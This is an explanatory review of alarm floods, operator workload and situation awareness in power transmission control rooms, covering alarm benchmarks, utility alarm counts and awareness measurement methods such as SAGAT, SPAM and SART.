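# Alarm Floods, Workload and Situation Awareness in Transmission Control Rooms

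## What do transmission operators do, and what do their tools tell them?

The transmission network consists of the high-voltage lines, transformers and substations that carry bulk power from generating plants to the local networks that serve customers. Operators in control rooms run it around the clock. They keep line flows and voltages within limits, switch equipment in and out for maintenance, and try to keep the grid ready for the next failure. They can't see the equipment from the control room, so they learn nearly everything about it from screens or by telephone. Researchers who study their work ask how many alarms operators can handle, how well they understand the state of the grid, how demanding the job is, and how much they trust their tools.

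"Transmission operator" can mean the person on shift or the organisation that employs them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the mandatory reliability standards for the continent's grids, uses the term for the organisation. Anderson, Kincic and colleagues (2024), in *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies*, count 180 of these organisations in North America. They are overseen by 18 reliability coordinators, each responsible for several transmission operators across a wide area. Transmission operators must follow their coordinator's directives because only the coordinator sees the whole region. Separate bodies, the balancing authorities, match generation to demand.

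### A shift in the control room

*Human Factors, Human-Machine Teaming, and the Cognitive Science of Real-Time Operations* (Andersen, Jefferson and Fallon, 2021) puts a shift at three to five dispatchers, who work 12 hours at a time and rotate between days and nights, with an overlap at handover. Anderson and colleagues picture a mid-sized control room with a shift supervisor, a lead operator and a second operator, who face a wall-sized diagram of the network. Their desk screens show live measurements and the results of network studies.

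Few transmission operators are engineers. In the United States, they mostly come from line and substation crews, or from running reactors and power systems on naval ships. NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires anyone in a real-time operating position to hold a NERC certificate. Anderson and colleagues say that operators reason from experience, written procedures and conversation with other people, and are sceptical of new technology. Their account is a sketch of an occupational culture based partly on older literature, not a survey result.

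Automatic generation control adjusts the output of power plants, but people take most other control actions. Operators send commands to remote equipment from the desk or telephone a field crew to drive out and operate it by hand. Spoken orders follow a three-way pattern in which the receiver repeats the instruction and the sender confirms it. Under NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard, a transmission operator must keep its area reliable through its own actions or by issuing instructions to others. Generator operators, distribution companies and balancing authorities must comply with these instructions unless the action is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements.

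Operators first use the actions that cost nothing. They can switch in capacitors, which raise local voltage, or reactors, which lower it. They can also change a generator's voltage setting, or take a line in or out of service. If that fails, they pay to move generation away from its cheapest pattern by raising output at one plant and lowering it at another, or by curtailing wind or solar. As a last resort, they shed load, which means deliberately cutting off customers to save the rest of the system.

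How fast operators must act depends on which limit is breached. A system operating limit protects equipment or keeps voltage in an acceptable range. An interconnection reliability operating limit guards against the more serious risks of instability and outages that cascade across a region. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, give the response time as immediate for a breach of an interconnection limit, five minutes for a severe frequency deviation, and thirty minutes for a voltage-based operating limit. A single event can require all three responses at once. Although action on an interconnection limit must begin immediately, Anderson and colleagues give 15 minutes as the usual time for getting back within it. The NERC standard has no single figure; each interconnection limit has its own maximum duration.

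The same standard requires an assessment of present and potential conditions at least every 30 minutes. Most utilities run one every five minutes, which leaves time to repair the model if the software fails to solve.

### One line trip, followed through the tools

Anderson and colleagues use an example from a training simulator, set on an invented network. Three parallel lines join two substations, Seattle and Renton. Line 3 is out of service, and lines 1 and 2 each carry about 70% of their thermal limit, the most power a line can carry without overheating. Suppose line 3 went out of service a moment ago because it sagged in the heat and touched a tree.

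Protective relays at the ends of the line detect the fault and open the circuit breakers in a fraction of a second, without human action. The power that line 3 was carrying moves at once to the remaining paths, mainly lines 1 and 2.

Information about the grid reaches the control room through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects measurements and equipment status from substations and carries commands back. Even a small or mid-sized transmission operator collects thousands of measurements every few seconds, and some of them will be wrong. A sensor may drift, or a failed communication link may leave the last good value on the screen, where it looks current. Experienced operators therefore check readings against each other. If a line shows zero flow, they check whether its breaker is open, as it ought to be. They also check whether the power flowing into a substation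 matches the power flowing out.

Alarm software compares the incoming data with set thresholds and posts a message for each change of status or limit crossed. A single line trip can produce several messages, reporting the opening of breakers at both ends, a relay operation, and perhaps a low voltage nearby. The software can also post an alarm for an event that never happened, or for a real event that requires no action. In a large disturbance, messages can arrive faster than anyone can read them.

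SCADA and the alarms feed the energy management system (EMS), a larger body of software that also contains the state estimator. Operators need the estimator because raw measurements have gaps and are never fully consistent. It combines the measurements with a mathematical model of the network to compute the voltage at every point where equipment connects. The usual method finds the voltages that minimize the sum of squared differences between measured and calculated values, giving more weight to accurate meters. The estimator then calculates line flows from the voltages. The model must have the right connections for this to work. If a faulty signal leaves line 3 wrongly marked as in service, the estimator may find no solution or a wrong one. Data faults and model faults are hard enough to tell apart that ReliabilityFirst (2023), one of the regional bodies that work with NERC, said utilities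 should be able to answer how they would distinguish them and when they would stop relying on the estimator.

Real-time contingency analysis starts from the estimator's solution and tests contingencies, which are losses of equipment. The software removes one line, transformer or generator from the solved case, recalculates the flows and voltages, compares them with the limits, then puts the item back and goes on to the next. It usually covers equipment above 99 kilovolts and generators of at least 50 megawatts, plus plausible double losses such as two lines on the same tower. One run can exceed 9,000 contingencies for an area as large as the western grid of the United States. The software labels a contingency "potentially harmful" if it would load equipment to 95% of its normal rating, and "harmful" if it would load equipment past 100% or push a voltage outside its limits. Runs typically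 start every five minutes, so just after line 3 trips, the list on the screen may still describe a network that includes it, unless somebody starts a new run by hand.

The operator does not have to wait for the contingency analysis. If lines 1 and 2 are each at 70% of their limits and line 1 also trips, line 2 has to carry both loads, or about 140% of its limit. In the simulator, contingency analysis calculated 134.8%, presumably because other routes would take some of the flow. The mental estimate was good enough to act on here, but Anderson and colleagues caution that such estimates become very difficult when the grid is in an unusual configuration, which is when the computed answer is most useful.

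This static calculation compares the grid before and after a loss and assumes that the transition is stable. It checks limits that engineers set in advance and cannot work out new ones as conditions change. In most versions it also leaves overloaded equipment in service, so it would report line 2 at 134.8% but not show that relays would trip line 2 as well and the disturbance would spread. Cassiadoro and colleagues add that errors in the network model can produce false warnings or, worse, hide a real problem. Sometimes the calculation finds no solution for a contingency. The operator must then treat it as a possible voltage collapse, and will usually telephone an engineer to find out whether the problem is in the grid or in the model.

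The operator then decides what to do. Anderson and colleagues describe this decision with a model that the psychologist Gary Klein developed from studying firefighters. An experienced person recognises the situation as a familiar type, thinks of one plausible action, and tests it mentally before considering another. Grid operators do the same but also test the action with computer studies. For Seattle and Renton, the operator might consider raising generation near Renton so that less power has to cross the two lines. The operator checks that the change would not create a new problem elsewhere and submits it to the reliability coordinator for approval.

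The operator acts before anything is overloaded, spending money or, in a bad case, cutting off customers to prevent the consequences of a failure that has not happened. It therefore matters a great deal whether operators believe the calculation that predicts those consequences. During a violent storm in Ohio in June 2022, after dozens of lines had gone out of service, the transmission operator and its coordinator studied what would happen if five elements were lost together, and called for 500 megawatts of load shedding in advance to prevent a cascade.

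Sometimes the tools are unavailable. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) counted 220 reported events over three years, 103 of them losses of the state estimator or contingency analysis. The median outage lasted about an hour, and none led to a loss of customer load. Reports fell from 88 in 2018 to 58 in 2020, but this is weak evidence that the software improved. A reporting rule that took effect in April 2019 covered only complete losses of monitoring or control, and NERC suspected that utilities had stopped reporting partial ones. Staff of FERC, the US federal energy regulator, worked with NERC and its regional bodies to review how nine coordinators and transmission operators assess the grid when data or tools fail.

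### Situation awareness and workload

Situation awareness is the standard term for an operator's grasp of what is going on. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley gave the usual definition in 1995. It has three levels, and the Seattle–Renton case includes an example of each.

- **Perception** is taking in the facts: line 3 has turned white on the display, and lines 1 and 2 read 70%.
- **Comprehension** is knowing what they mean: the line really has tripped, this is no telemetry fault, and the other two are now carrying its load.
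- **Projection** is seeing what could come next: if line 1 goes, line 2 will overload and trip.

An operator can perceive the current state of the system (the first level of situation awareness) and still fail to project what will happen next (the third). Contingency analysis exists largely to help with projection, but even a correct result contributes to awareness only if somebody reads, understands and believes it. NERC reasonably treats the loss of software functions as a risk to situation awareness, but its outage statistics count software failures and don't measure what the people on shift understood.

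Workload is the mental demand of a task relative to the capacity the operator has for it. A line trip that is easy to handle on a quiet night is much harder during a storm, when the operator is also answering telephones and writing a switching order. Andersen and colleagues borrow a distinction from educational psychology between load that comes from the problem itself and load that comes from how information is presented. Working out whether two overloads share a cause is the first kind, and searching several displays for the answer is the second. Control rooms have plenty of the second kind. Cassiadoro and colleagues found little connection between the outputs of different tools, so staff have to combine them in their heads. They also warn that repetitive tasks can bore people into making errors, so too little work is a risk as well.

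### Alarms, computed warnings and ML advisories

Strictly, an alarm is a notification of an abnormal condition that needs a timely response, though many messages that control rooms call alarms need none. An alarm reports something that has already happened, and the operator can check it against the measurement behind it. A computed warning describes what would happen after a possible event, for example that line 2 will carry 134.8% of its limit if line 1 trips. The warning comes from applying physical equations to a model of the network. When it is wrong, an engineer can in principle trace the error to a bad reading, a wrong breaker status or an outdated rating.

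An ML advisory is a warning, diagnosis, forecast or recommended action from a machine-learning system, which the operator may accept or reject. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) studied an early prototype called ACAT, a neural network that recommends actions for clearing the violations that contingency analysis finds, such as the overload on line 2. Such a system learns from example cases, so the quality of its advice depends on how closely those cases match the current grid, and an operator has no simple way to judge this. Anderson and colleagues say that few, if any, ML tools for contingency analysis had reached utility control rooms by 2024 because the grid's layout changes constantly.

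Forecasting is further along, and Wenskovitch and colleagues single out predictions of demand, wind and solar output as a notable use. There is also clear interest in going beyond forecasts. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the organisation that runs most of the Texas grid, describes ML systems that could give operators real-time recommendations. The US national laboratory NREL has worked on eGridGPT, a language-model assistant for control rooms.

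### Who studies operators

Much of the American work comes from national laboratories, above all Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, whose staff contributed to all four of the studies by named authors cited here. NERC contributes event reports and guidance, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) does research for utilities. In Europe, transmission companies work with universities. Experiments on certified operators are rare, largely because of staffing. There are few operators, and an employer that lends out one member of a shift of three to five must find cover or use someone's rest day between 12-hour shifts. Andersen and colleagues ended their 2021 presentation by asking for utilities that could spare operators for about an hour to fill in a survey. Operators may also be reluctant to help, since the same presentation lists their complaints about developers, including inadequately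 tested tools that added work through false alarms. Wenskovitch and colleagues tried out a method for evaluating ACAT with a heart-rate harness, performance scores and a trust questionnaire, and reported results from one pilot participant.

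## What is an alarm flood, and how often does one occur?

Alarm systems are usually measured against two standards, ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation (ISA), and its international counterpart, IEC 62682. Both address process plants such as refineries and chemical works, where an operator at a console watches temperatures, pressures and levels. The strict definition of an alarm, which requires a timely response, comes from these standards. The 2009 definition, as given in Control Engineering's *Implementing Alarm Management per the ANSI/ISA-18.2 Standard*, requires only a response, and the later version that Siemens (2021) quotes adds "timely". For transmission control rooms, Bhatt, Patel and colleagues (2017), in *Improvements in Transmission Control Center Alarm Management Practices*, take "timely" to mean anything from immediately to within 30 minutes.

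Siemens concludes from the definition that engineers should not configure an alarm for an event that needs no response from the operator. By that rule, a message that a voltage has come back within its limits is not an alarm, even if it beeps and flashes like one.

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. Under the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre's guidance, *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five do. The lower end threshold prevents one long flood from being counted as several short ones when the rate dips to nine. Bhatt and colleagues use a slightly lower starting threshold of ten or more.

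### Where 150 and 300 a day come from

Bhatt and colleagues report that the standards treat 150 alarms a day as acceptable and 300 as the most an operator can manage. ISA Interchange, the International Society of Automation's blog, gives nearly equivalent hourly limits: fewer than six alarms is very likely acceptable, 12 is about the maximum, and more than 30 is very likely too demanding. It adds that not everyone agrees with these numbers.

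They rest on the IChemE Safety Centre's assumption that an operator needs ten minutes on average to assess an alarm, act on it and see the process recover before taking on the next one. One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day, close to 150, and two every ten minutes is 288, close to 300. If alarms did take ten minutes on average, 144 of them would fill all 24 hours and leave no time for switching orders or the telephone.

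Several documents give the same figures, but they draw on one another, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. ISA drew on an earlier British guide, EEMUA 191, when it wrote its standard, and the international standard is based on ISA's. Emerson's *Alarm Management by Numbers* adds that companies often copy their targets from the EEMUA guidance. Field research from the period when EEMUA issued its guide also concerned plants. *Alarming performance* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1998) surveyed alarm management in chemical and power plants for the British safety regulator.

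IChemE Safety Centre tells other industries to calibrate the refinery benchmarks to their own situation, and grid control rooms have good reasons to do so. Relays have usually cleared a fault before the operator sees any message about it, and the remaining work may take two minutes or half an hour. A transmission network also lies outdoors across a whole region, so a single storm can trip dozens of lines in an afternoon. But the time a person needs to read and understand a message does not depend much on the industry, so it seems fair to use the benchmarks as a rough scale. A desk that gets 400 alarms a day is not necessarily unsafe, but at 1,500 a day nobody can give each message the response that the definition of an alarm demands.

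### Why one fault fills the list

The trip of line 3 between Seattle and Renton could easily produce nine messages: two from the breakers, four from the relays if each end has two, and three if voltages dip below their limits at three nearby substations. Extra loading on lines 1 and 2 could add more. When the line goes back into service, there are nine more messages as the breakers close, the relays reset and the voltages return to normal. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how one fault alone can pass the flood threshold.

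The flood gets worse if the same storm knocks out a data link, because every device behind the link may generate one message when contact is lost and another when it returns. Some messages are not caused by a grid event. A voltage that hovers around its limit, or a worn contact, can switch an alarm on and off repeatedly, which engineers call chattering.

### One switching desk at FirstEnergy

As early as 1989, *Survey on excessive alarms* (Prince, Wollenberg and Bertoignolli) reported that most respondents from power control centres thought their operators had too many alarms to deal with, particularly in emergencies.

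EPRI returned to the problem between 2014 and 2016 with two workshops, two surveys, three site visits and a literature search. After the August 2015 workshop, survey respondents rated six alarm issues, including nuisance alarms and floods, root-cause analysis, and training, on a scale from one to five. Bhatt and colleagues, who presented the work, do not say how many people responded or name the three sites, so the work is best read as informed industry opinion. Their main observation is that the alarm list in transmission control centres is a scrolling stream of three kinds of message: alarms that need action soon, status information that helps operators follow the state of the grid, and information for equipment staff that operators don't need.

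The same presentation includes an alarm count from a working transmission desk, which is rarer. FirstEnergy, an American utility group, analysed 181 days of messages at one switching desk in its western area, beginning in October 2016. The desk received 275,565 alarms. FirstEnergy gives the average as 786 a day, with a minimum of 170 and a peak of 6,467, and found the desk in flood 26.3% of the time.

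Even the quietest day was above the "acceptable" benchmark, and the stated average is more than two and a half times the maximum benchmark. The peak day averaged one message every 13 seconds. Floods took up more than six hours a day, whereas the IChemE Safety Centre's target for process plants is below 1% of the time, or about 14 minutes a day.

The stated average of 786 alarms a day does not match the total, since 275,565 alarms over 181 days is about 1,522 a day. Bhatt and colleagues do not explain the difference, but they report that almost half of the alarms were return-to-normal messages. Excluding those would bring the average down to roughly 786, which is probably how they calculated it. If so, the average counts only new conditions, and the operator's screen showed about twice as many lines.

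Much of the volume had little to do with power flows. Communication alarms made up 35.9% of the total, and about half of them were classed as non-critical. Voltage alarms made up another 18.1%. A single device at one substation produced 34,502 messages, or 12.5% of the total (the presentation incorrectly gives 11.4%). One transformer alarm produced another 24,772, so two points in the western area accounted for about a fifth of everything the desk received. Under the IChemE Safety Centre's guidance, a system performs poorly if its *ten* most frequent alarms together make up more than 5% of the total.

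FirstEnergy concluded that it was asking operators to decide which alarms to ignore, and that fixing a few items would cut the alarm volume a great deal. Most remedies start with fixes of this kind.

The count comes from one desk at one company over one autumn and winter, and nothing shows that the desk was typical. The company was also looking for problems to fix. Still, the count covers six months of ordinary operation, so one bad week is unlikely to explain a flood share of 26%.

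### Alarms come in bunches

A daily average would be a good guide to an operator's burden if alarms arrived independently and at a steady rate. That assumption can be checked against the FirstEnergy figures. A day has 144 ten-minute windows, so the average number of alarms per window, λ, is the daily average divided by 144. If alarms arrive at random at a constant rate, the probability that a window holds exactly *k* alarms follows the Poisson formula, e^(−λ) λ^k / k!. The expected share of windows with ten or more alarms is one minus the sum of these probabilities from *k* = 0 to 9.

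At 786 alarms a day, λ is about 5.5, and about 5% of windows would reach ten. At 1,522 a day, λ is about 10.6, and about 61% would. FirstEnergy reported 26.3%, which matches neither. (Starting the count at eleven, as the stricter definition does, lowers the two predictions to about 2% and 49%, and the mismatch remains.)

Although the two errors run in opposite directions, both indicate that the messages arrived in bunches. On the lower count, the desk was in flood five times as often as it would have been with steady arrivals, so some windows must have held far more messages than average. On the higher count, steady arrivals would have kept the desk in flood most of the time, but it was in flood for only a quarter of the time because many of the messages arrived in the same windows, leaving the others fairly quiet.

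If the quiet ten-minute windows held three messages each, the flooded ones would have averaged about 12 on the lower count and 32 on the higher. The higher figure is about one message every 19 seconds.

Alarms bunch on some days, as the range from 170 to 6,467 shows, and they must also bunch within days. The daily totals don't show how much of each kind of bunching there is, or which floods came from real disturbances and which from one chattering device. Six hours of flood a day is far too much for grid emergencies alone, so faulty points and communication failures probably caused a good part of it. Operators who see a full list on most shifts, usually for no important reason, have little cause to treat the next one as a warning, and repeated false alarms can also reduce their trust in other tools.

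Benchmarks based on average alarm rates can also hide bunching. A desk could average 150 alarms a day and still receive 100 in the 20 minutes after a major fault. ISA Interchange notes that reviewing a plant's alarms one by one lowers the average, but if floods remain, operators get no help when they most need it. The IChemE Safety Centre observes that most alarm systems fail during an upset, when they should be most useful, and that operators then tend to abandon the alarm list and look for the cause some other way.

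Thirty messages in ten minutes may all describe the same event, in which case they don't need thirty separate responses. The operator still has to work out which messages belong together and whether any of them comes from an unrelated fault, which would look like just another line on the screen. A raw count of messages can therefore overstate the number of problems and still not reflect how hard it is to find the important one.

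### Newer counts

The more recent figures suggest that the potential for floods has grown. Transgrid, which runs the transmission network in New South Wales, had about 18,000 "alarms and alarm monitoring points" in 2015, 36,000 in 2023 and 55,000 in February 2025, according to its *SSR Operability Contingent Project Application* (2026). The number grew more after 2023 than in the previous eight years. It appears to count what is set up to raise an alarm, and it cannot be converted into alarms per day. It also comes from an application for funding to upgrade the control room, so Transgrid had a reason to stress the growth. But the company had already spent 2.96 million Australian dollars on reducing alarm volumes, which suggests that the people running the room saw a real problem.

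The changing grid is part of the cause. EPRI's *Evolving Transgrid's Operational Technology (OT) Capability* (2025), a study that Transgrid commissioned, reports that the number of generator operators dealing with the control centre more than quadrupled between 2015 and 2024, while the number of generation connections almost doubled. As wind and solar farms connect, the grid will gain more lines, transformers and protection devices, each of which brings more data points.

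Local distribution networks have even more devices. In *Keeping Up with the Landscape*, Hemmati, Custer and colleagues (2023) analysed the alarm log of OG&E, a utility in Oklahoma, for the first five months of 2023. Voltage regulators produced over a million entries in January, 92.9% of that month's total, but these alarms switched on and off so quickly that they never appeared on the operators' screens. A log can therefore contain many times more alarms than anyone saw. FirstEnergy's total is of alarms "received", so it may include some that hardly anyone had time to read.

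Even excluding the regulators, OG&E's operators had thousands of alarms a day to acknowledge. The volume varied widely. One type of recloser, a switch that opens on a fault and then tries to restore supply, generated 2,981 alarms in April and 184,782 in May. For a second type, Hemmati and colleagues attribute some of the large daily spikes to small local storms and lost communications. These figures are for distribution, and a transmission desk would have fewer devices and a different mix, but its alarms bunch in the same way.

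### How operators work through the list

The counts don't show what people do with the alarms, and the closest observational evidence on that comes from a railway. In *Alarm handling for health monitoring*, Dadashi, Wilson and colleagues (2016) studied a control room that controls the electricity supply to train lines in London. Like transmission operators, its staff watch a SCADA display, open and close circuit breakers remotely, and isolate sections so that crews can work safely.

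Six operators, half of that room's staff, took part. The researchers observed four sessions of four and a half hours, two by day and two by night, and filmed each alarm from the siren until the operator cleared it. They noted which displays, papers and telephones the operator used in every 15-second interval. Afterwards the operator explained what had happened and picked the matching strategies from a list.

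The study had 22 alarm episodes in 18 hours, little more than one an hour. It therefore contains no flood and can't show how operators behave in one, but it does show that people take shortcuts even when alarms are rare.

Half the episodes were "expected": maintenance or testing had set off the alarm, and the operator knew about the work. These took 22.7 seconds on average, based on the paper's total for the 11 episodes, although the paper gives the average as 41.6. The 11 unexpected alarms averaged 78 seconds and ranged from 30 to 152. An alarm counted as cleared once there was a plan for the fault, and the repair itself could take much longer. These times are still far below the ten minutes that the process-plant benchmark allows, which is another reason to test that benchmark before applying it to transmission control rooms.

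Operators went through four stages: noticing the alarm, accepting it as genuine, analysing the cause and clearing it. They first sorted alarms by colour and type, and when several arrived together, they queued them by their likely effect on safety and train delays. To judge whether an alarm was genuine and what it meant, they compared it with cases they remembered. If no past case quite fitted, they stretched the evidence to match one, which the researchers call extrapolation. Then they tried the remedy that had worked before. In one long episode, the operator had to check three possible routes to find the affected breaker and then close breakers one at a time, because the software did not allow several at once.

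These habits are mostly sensible, and an operator without them would be very slow, but they can lead an operator to match an alarm to the wrong cause. During night shifts, when planned work causes most alarms, operators worried about mistaking a real fault for maintenance work. They recalled unexpected alarms from areas where people were working, which they first took for part of the job. They noticed in time, but said the consequences could have been serious. An operator at a transmission desk that receives hundreds of messages a day, many from the same few faulty points, has far more chances to make that mistake.

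Operators judged that six of the 11 unexpected alarms came with excessive or duplicated information and five with too little. The first group took about twice as long to handle. With so few alarms, this is only weak evidence that too much information slows operators more than too little, but it fits the complaint that operators spend their effort sorting messages.

Investigating one alarm on a large power grid can take a lot of searching. For *Control Room of the Future*, Goodwin, Vered and colleagues (2026) fitted eye-tracking glasses to two people in the training room of the Australian Energy Market Operator, which runs the country's eastern grid with the transmission companies. One was an operator with about two years' experience and the other a specialist with five. In a simulated routine shift, the specialist took two and a half minutes to investigate a line-trip alarm, using four applications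 and ten windows and switching between them 14 times. At the rate that marks the start of a flood, two or three more alarms would have arrived in that time.

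## How are situation awareness and workload measured?

To find out whether operators understood what was happening, researchers have to question them, watch them, or judge them by their results. They also need a list of what the operators should have known. An alarm log records how many messages reached a desk, and eye-tracking glasses can record how many windows an operator opened to investigate one of them, but neither measures understanding.

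### Finding out what operators need to know

The usual way to draw up such a list is goal-directed task analysis. Endsley's *Determining SA Requirements* describes how to identify a job's goals, then the decisions each goal involves, then the information each decision depends on. Most of this comes from interviews with experienced people.

Suppose an operator's goal is to keep the voltage at a substation within limits. One decision is whether to ask a nearby power plant for more reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that supports voltage. The operator needs to know the present voltage (perception) and whether the plant is connected to the substation (comprehension), and has to estimate how far the voltage will rise (projection). A finished task analysis lists such needs, so it also provides questions for testing situation awareness. Connors, Endsley and Jones applied the method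 to the grid in *Situation Awareness in the Power Transmission and Distribution Industry* (2007).

Experts asked about their goals tend to describe situations they already know. Cognitive work analysis instead starts from the system and its constraints. *Work Domain Analysis of Electric Transmission Networks and Operation* (Hilliard, Brath and Jamieson, 2024) presents a model of the transmission system and its constraints, built from the distinctions that experts at a North American transmission operator use. The model covers weather and fuel as well as power flow and stability. *Exploring Electric Transmission Operation with Cognitive Work Analysis Models* (Üreten, Olatoye and colleagues, 2021) presents a preliminary analysis of operators' control tasks, intended for a display that would help novices in particular.

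Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) studied telephone transcripts from 14 August 2003, when a cascade of failures blacked out a large part of the north-eastern United States and Ontario, affecting more than 50 million people. The official investigators named inadequate situation awareness as one of the causes. For *Human Factors for Situation Assessment in Power Grid Operations*, Guttromson, Greitzer and colleagues (2007) reviewed 619 pages of transcripts, with more than 400 speakers at over 50 organisations. They chose nine conversations that represented frequently recurring activities and noted what each person asked for and why. They also analysed transcripts of interviews with eight experts, held four interviews of their own with operators and regional coordinators, and used summaries of discussions among 14 operators and 12 trainers.

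Callers wanted to know the physical state of the grid, such as which lines had tripped and how heavily others were loaded. They also wanted to know what other operators were doing or about to do, which hardly any control-room tool was designed to show. They often asked for facts already available on a display, partly because they wanted a second source. Nearly a third of the exchanges were greetings or checks that the caller had reached the right person.

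Guttromson and colleagues also noticed that operators treated some excursions beyond the usual limits as normal because they happened so often. A test question such as "Is the system in a normal state?" therefore has no fixed right answer if operators and engineers define "normal" differently.

Transcripts record what people asked for, and an operator who already understood the situation had less reason to call. The transcripts are therefore better evidence of what information operators lacked or doubted than of what they knew. The close analysis is also based on nine conversations from one exceptional day.

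### Following understanding through a conversation

Greitzer and Podmore (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making in Power Grid Operations*, tried to trace awareness step by step during an incident. Their scenario is set several days into the recovery from a blackout. The grid has split into islands, sections that each run on their own generation. Three operators, called West, Central and East, are working with a reliability coordinator to join West's island to Central's. The voltage is too high at West's Homer substation and too low at Central's Moses substation, and they must bring the two voltages closer before closing the breaker between the substations.

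East offers to raise the reactive output of its Locher power station and does so three times, by 50 megavars each time, but Central sees no change in the voltage at Moses. Central then notices that the flow on the line from Locher has not changed either, although SCADA shows the breakers at both ends closed. A crew finds the breaker at Moses open. A faulty switch has been reporting the wrong position, and East and Central were never connected.

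Central and West have to find another solution. The line between their substations is live from the Homer end but open at Moses. An energised line with no load acts as a capacitor, and this one is feeding about 15 megavars into Homer, where the voltage is already too high. Central suggests that West disconnect the line and that Central energise it from Moses, where the voltage is low and the same megavars would raise it.

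Greitzer and Podmore listed every object the speakers mentioned (72), every action (55) and every remark about the state of the grid, and matched the remarks to Endsley's three levels. They place West, Central and the coordinator at level 1 until step 79 of the conversation, when West points out that the line is a source of megavars. Three steps later, Central proposes moving it and predicts the effect, which is level 3. Greitzer and Podmore conclude that an analyst can track each operator's awareness very precisely from what the operators say.

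That conclusion is too strong, because industry experts scripted the conversation. Its orderly progression through the levels may reflect how experts think operators reason, or just how people write training exercises. Greitzer and Podmore call it remarkable that everyone accepted the first workable plan, as Klein's recognition model predicts, but the scriptwriters also chose that outcome.

The levels also describe the kind of remark a person makes, and a remark can be wrong at any level. East's expectation that more output at Locher would raise the voltage at Moses was a projection, and a reasonable one for somebody who believed the breaker signal. An analyst who only sorted remarks by type would give East credit for it, but would give none to an operator who understood everything and said nothing. Greitzer and Podmore say that somebody needs to analyse more scenarios to see whether this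 one is typical.

### Stopping the simulation to ask

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) avoids both problems by asking questions that have right answers. Endsley developed it in the 1980s for fighter pilots. While the operator works in a simulator, the researcher stops the simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens and asks questions about the situation. The simulation then resumes, and the researcher marks the answers against the simulator's record.

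Suppose the researcher simulates the Locher episode, stops the simulation just after East's third increase, and asks Central these invented questions. The last column gives the answers of an operator who has watched the voltage carefully but still believes the breaker signal.

| Level | Question | Correct answer | This operator's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | Since Locher began raising its output, has the voltage at Moses risen, fallen or stayed the same? | Stayed the same | Stayed the same | 1 |
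| 2. Comprehension | Is the line from Locher closed at both ends, open at one end or open at both? | Open at one end | Closed at both ends | 0 |
| 3. Projection | If Locher adds another 50 megavars, will the voltage at Moses rise, fall or stay the same? | Stay the same | Rise | 0 |

The operator has the facts but has not worked out what they mean, and so predicts wrongly. A warning that the line's flow is inconsistent with its breaker positions might help, but a bigger voltage display would not.

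One stop gives very little data, so researchers use several. Suppose an operator answers three questions, one at each level, at each of four stops, and gets four right at level 1, two at level 2 and one at level 3. The total is 7 out of 12, or 58%. Reporting the levels separately shows the drop from level 1 to level 3, which the total hides, but each level has only four questions. With three possible answers to each question, someone guessing at random would get at least one of the four level 3 questions right about 80% of the time, so this operator's single correct projection is no evidence of an ability to project.

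SAGAT's main weakness for control rooms is its reliance on memory. Operators can read hundreds of voltages from their screens instead of memorising them, so someone who knows where to look may do the job well and still score badly. The questions also have to be about things that matter at that moment. The method only works in a simulator, because a live grid can't be frozen. Pausing the simulation might also disturb the operator's thinking, though in Endsley's early tests with pilots the pauses had no measurable effect on how they flew the rest of the mission.

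### Asking while the work goes on

Francis Durso and colleagues devised the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) for air traffic controllers. The simulation keeps running and the screens stay on during questioning. The researcher signals that a question is waiting, and the operator accepts it when ready. The delay before accepting is a sign of workload. The researcher then asks the question and times the answer. A quick correct answer suggests that the operator knew it or knew where to find it.

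If Central takes 8 seconds to accept a question about the voltage at Moses and 3 seconds to answer it correctly, the 8 seconds measure workload and the 3 seconds measure awareness. An operator who needs 20 seconds to find the voltage gets a worse awareness score, even if the answer is also correct.

SPAM suits grid operators, who already spend much of a disturbance answering questions by telephone. However, a question can give away the answer. A careful operator who is asked whether the line from Locher is closed at both ends will check the flow as well as the breaker symbols, and may discover the fault only because of the question. SPAM can also fail to measure awareness at the worst moments, since an overwhelmed operator may not accept the question until the trouble has passed.

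The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which the British researcher R. M. Taylor developed for aircrew, asks operators to rate themselves. They score ten items from 1 to 7 after the task. Three items concern the demands of the situation, such as its complexity. Four concern the attention the person could supply, including concentration and spare mental capacity. The other three concern understanding, such as how familiar the situation was. The score is understanding minus the difference between demand and supply:

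SART = U − (D − S)

An operator whose ratings total 15 for understanding, 16 for demand and 18 for supply scores 15 − (16 − 18) = 17, on a scale from −14 to 46.

SART is easy to administer, and a researcher can use it after a real shift. But it can't detect a mistake that the operator hasn't noticed. Before the crew's visit, everyone in the Locher episode could sincerely have reported a good understanding of a connection that did not exist. The score also depends partly on workload, because a more demanding situation lowers it even when the operator understands the situation just as well. SART is more useful as a measure of confidence, and comparing SART and SAGAT scores could show which operators are confident but wrong.

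### Watching the eyes and the results

Eye tracking measures where people look, without asking them questions. The equipment records fixations, the short periods when the eyes rest on one spot, and researchers count the fixations on each part of a display and total their length. In *The Use of Eye Tracking as a Measure of Situation Awareness*, Gooris, Peres and colleagues (2022) tried it on three people who already knew the simulation. The paper describes them in one place as experienced students standing in for operators and in another as subject matter experts. They ran a simulated network of 42 buses, the points where lines and equipment connect, while a tornado knocked out three transmission lines. They had to prevent a cascade, cut off as few customers as possible and keep equipment within its limits.

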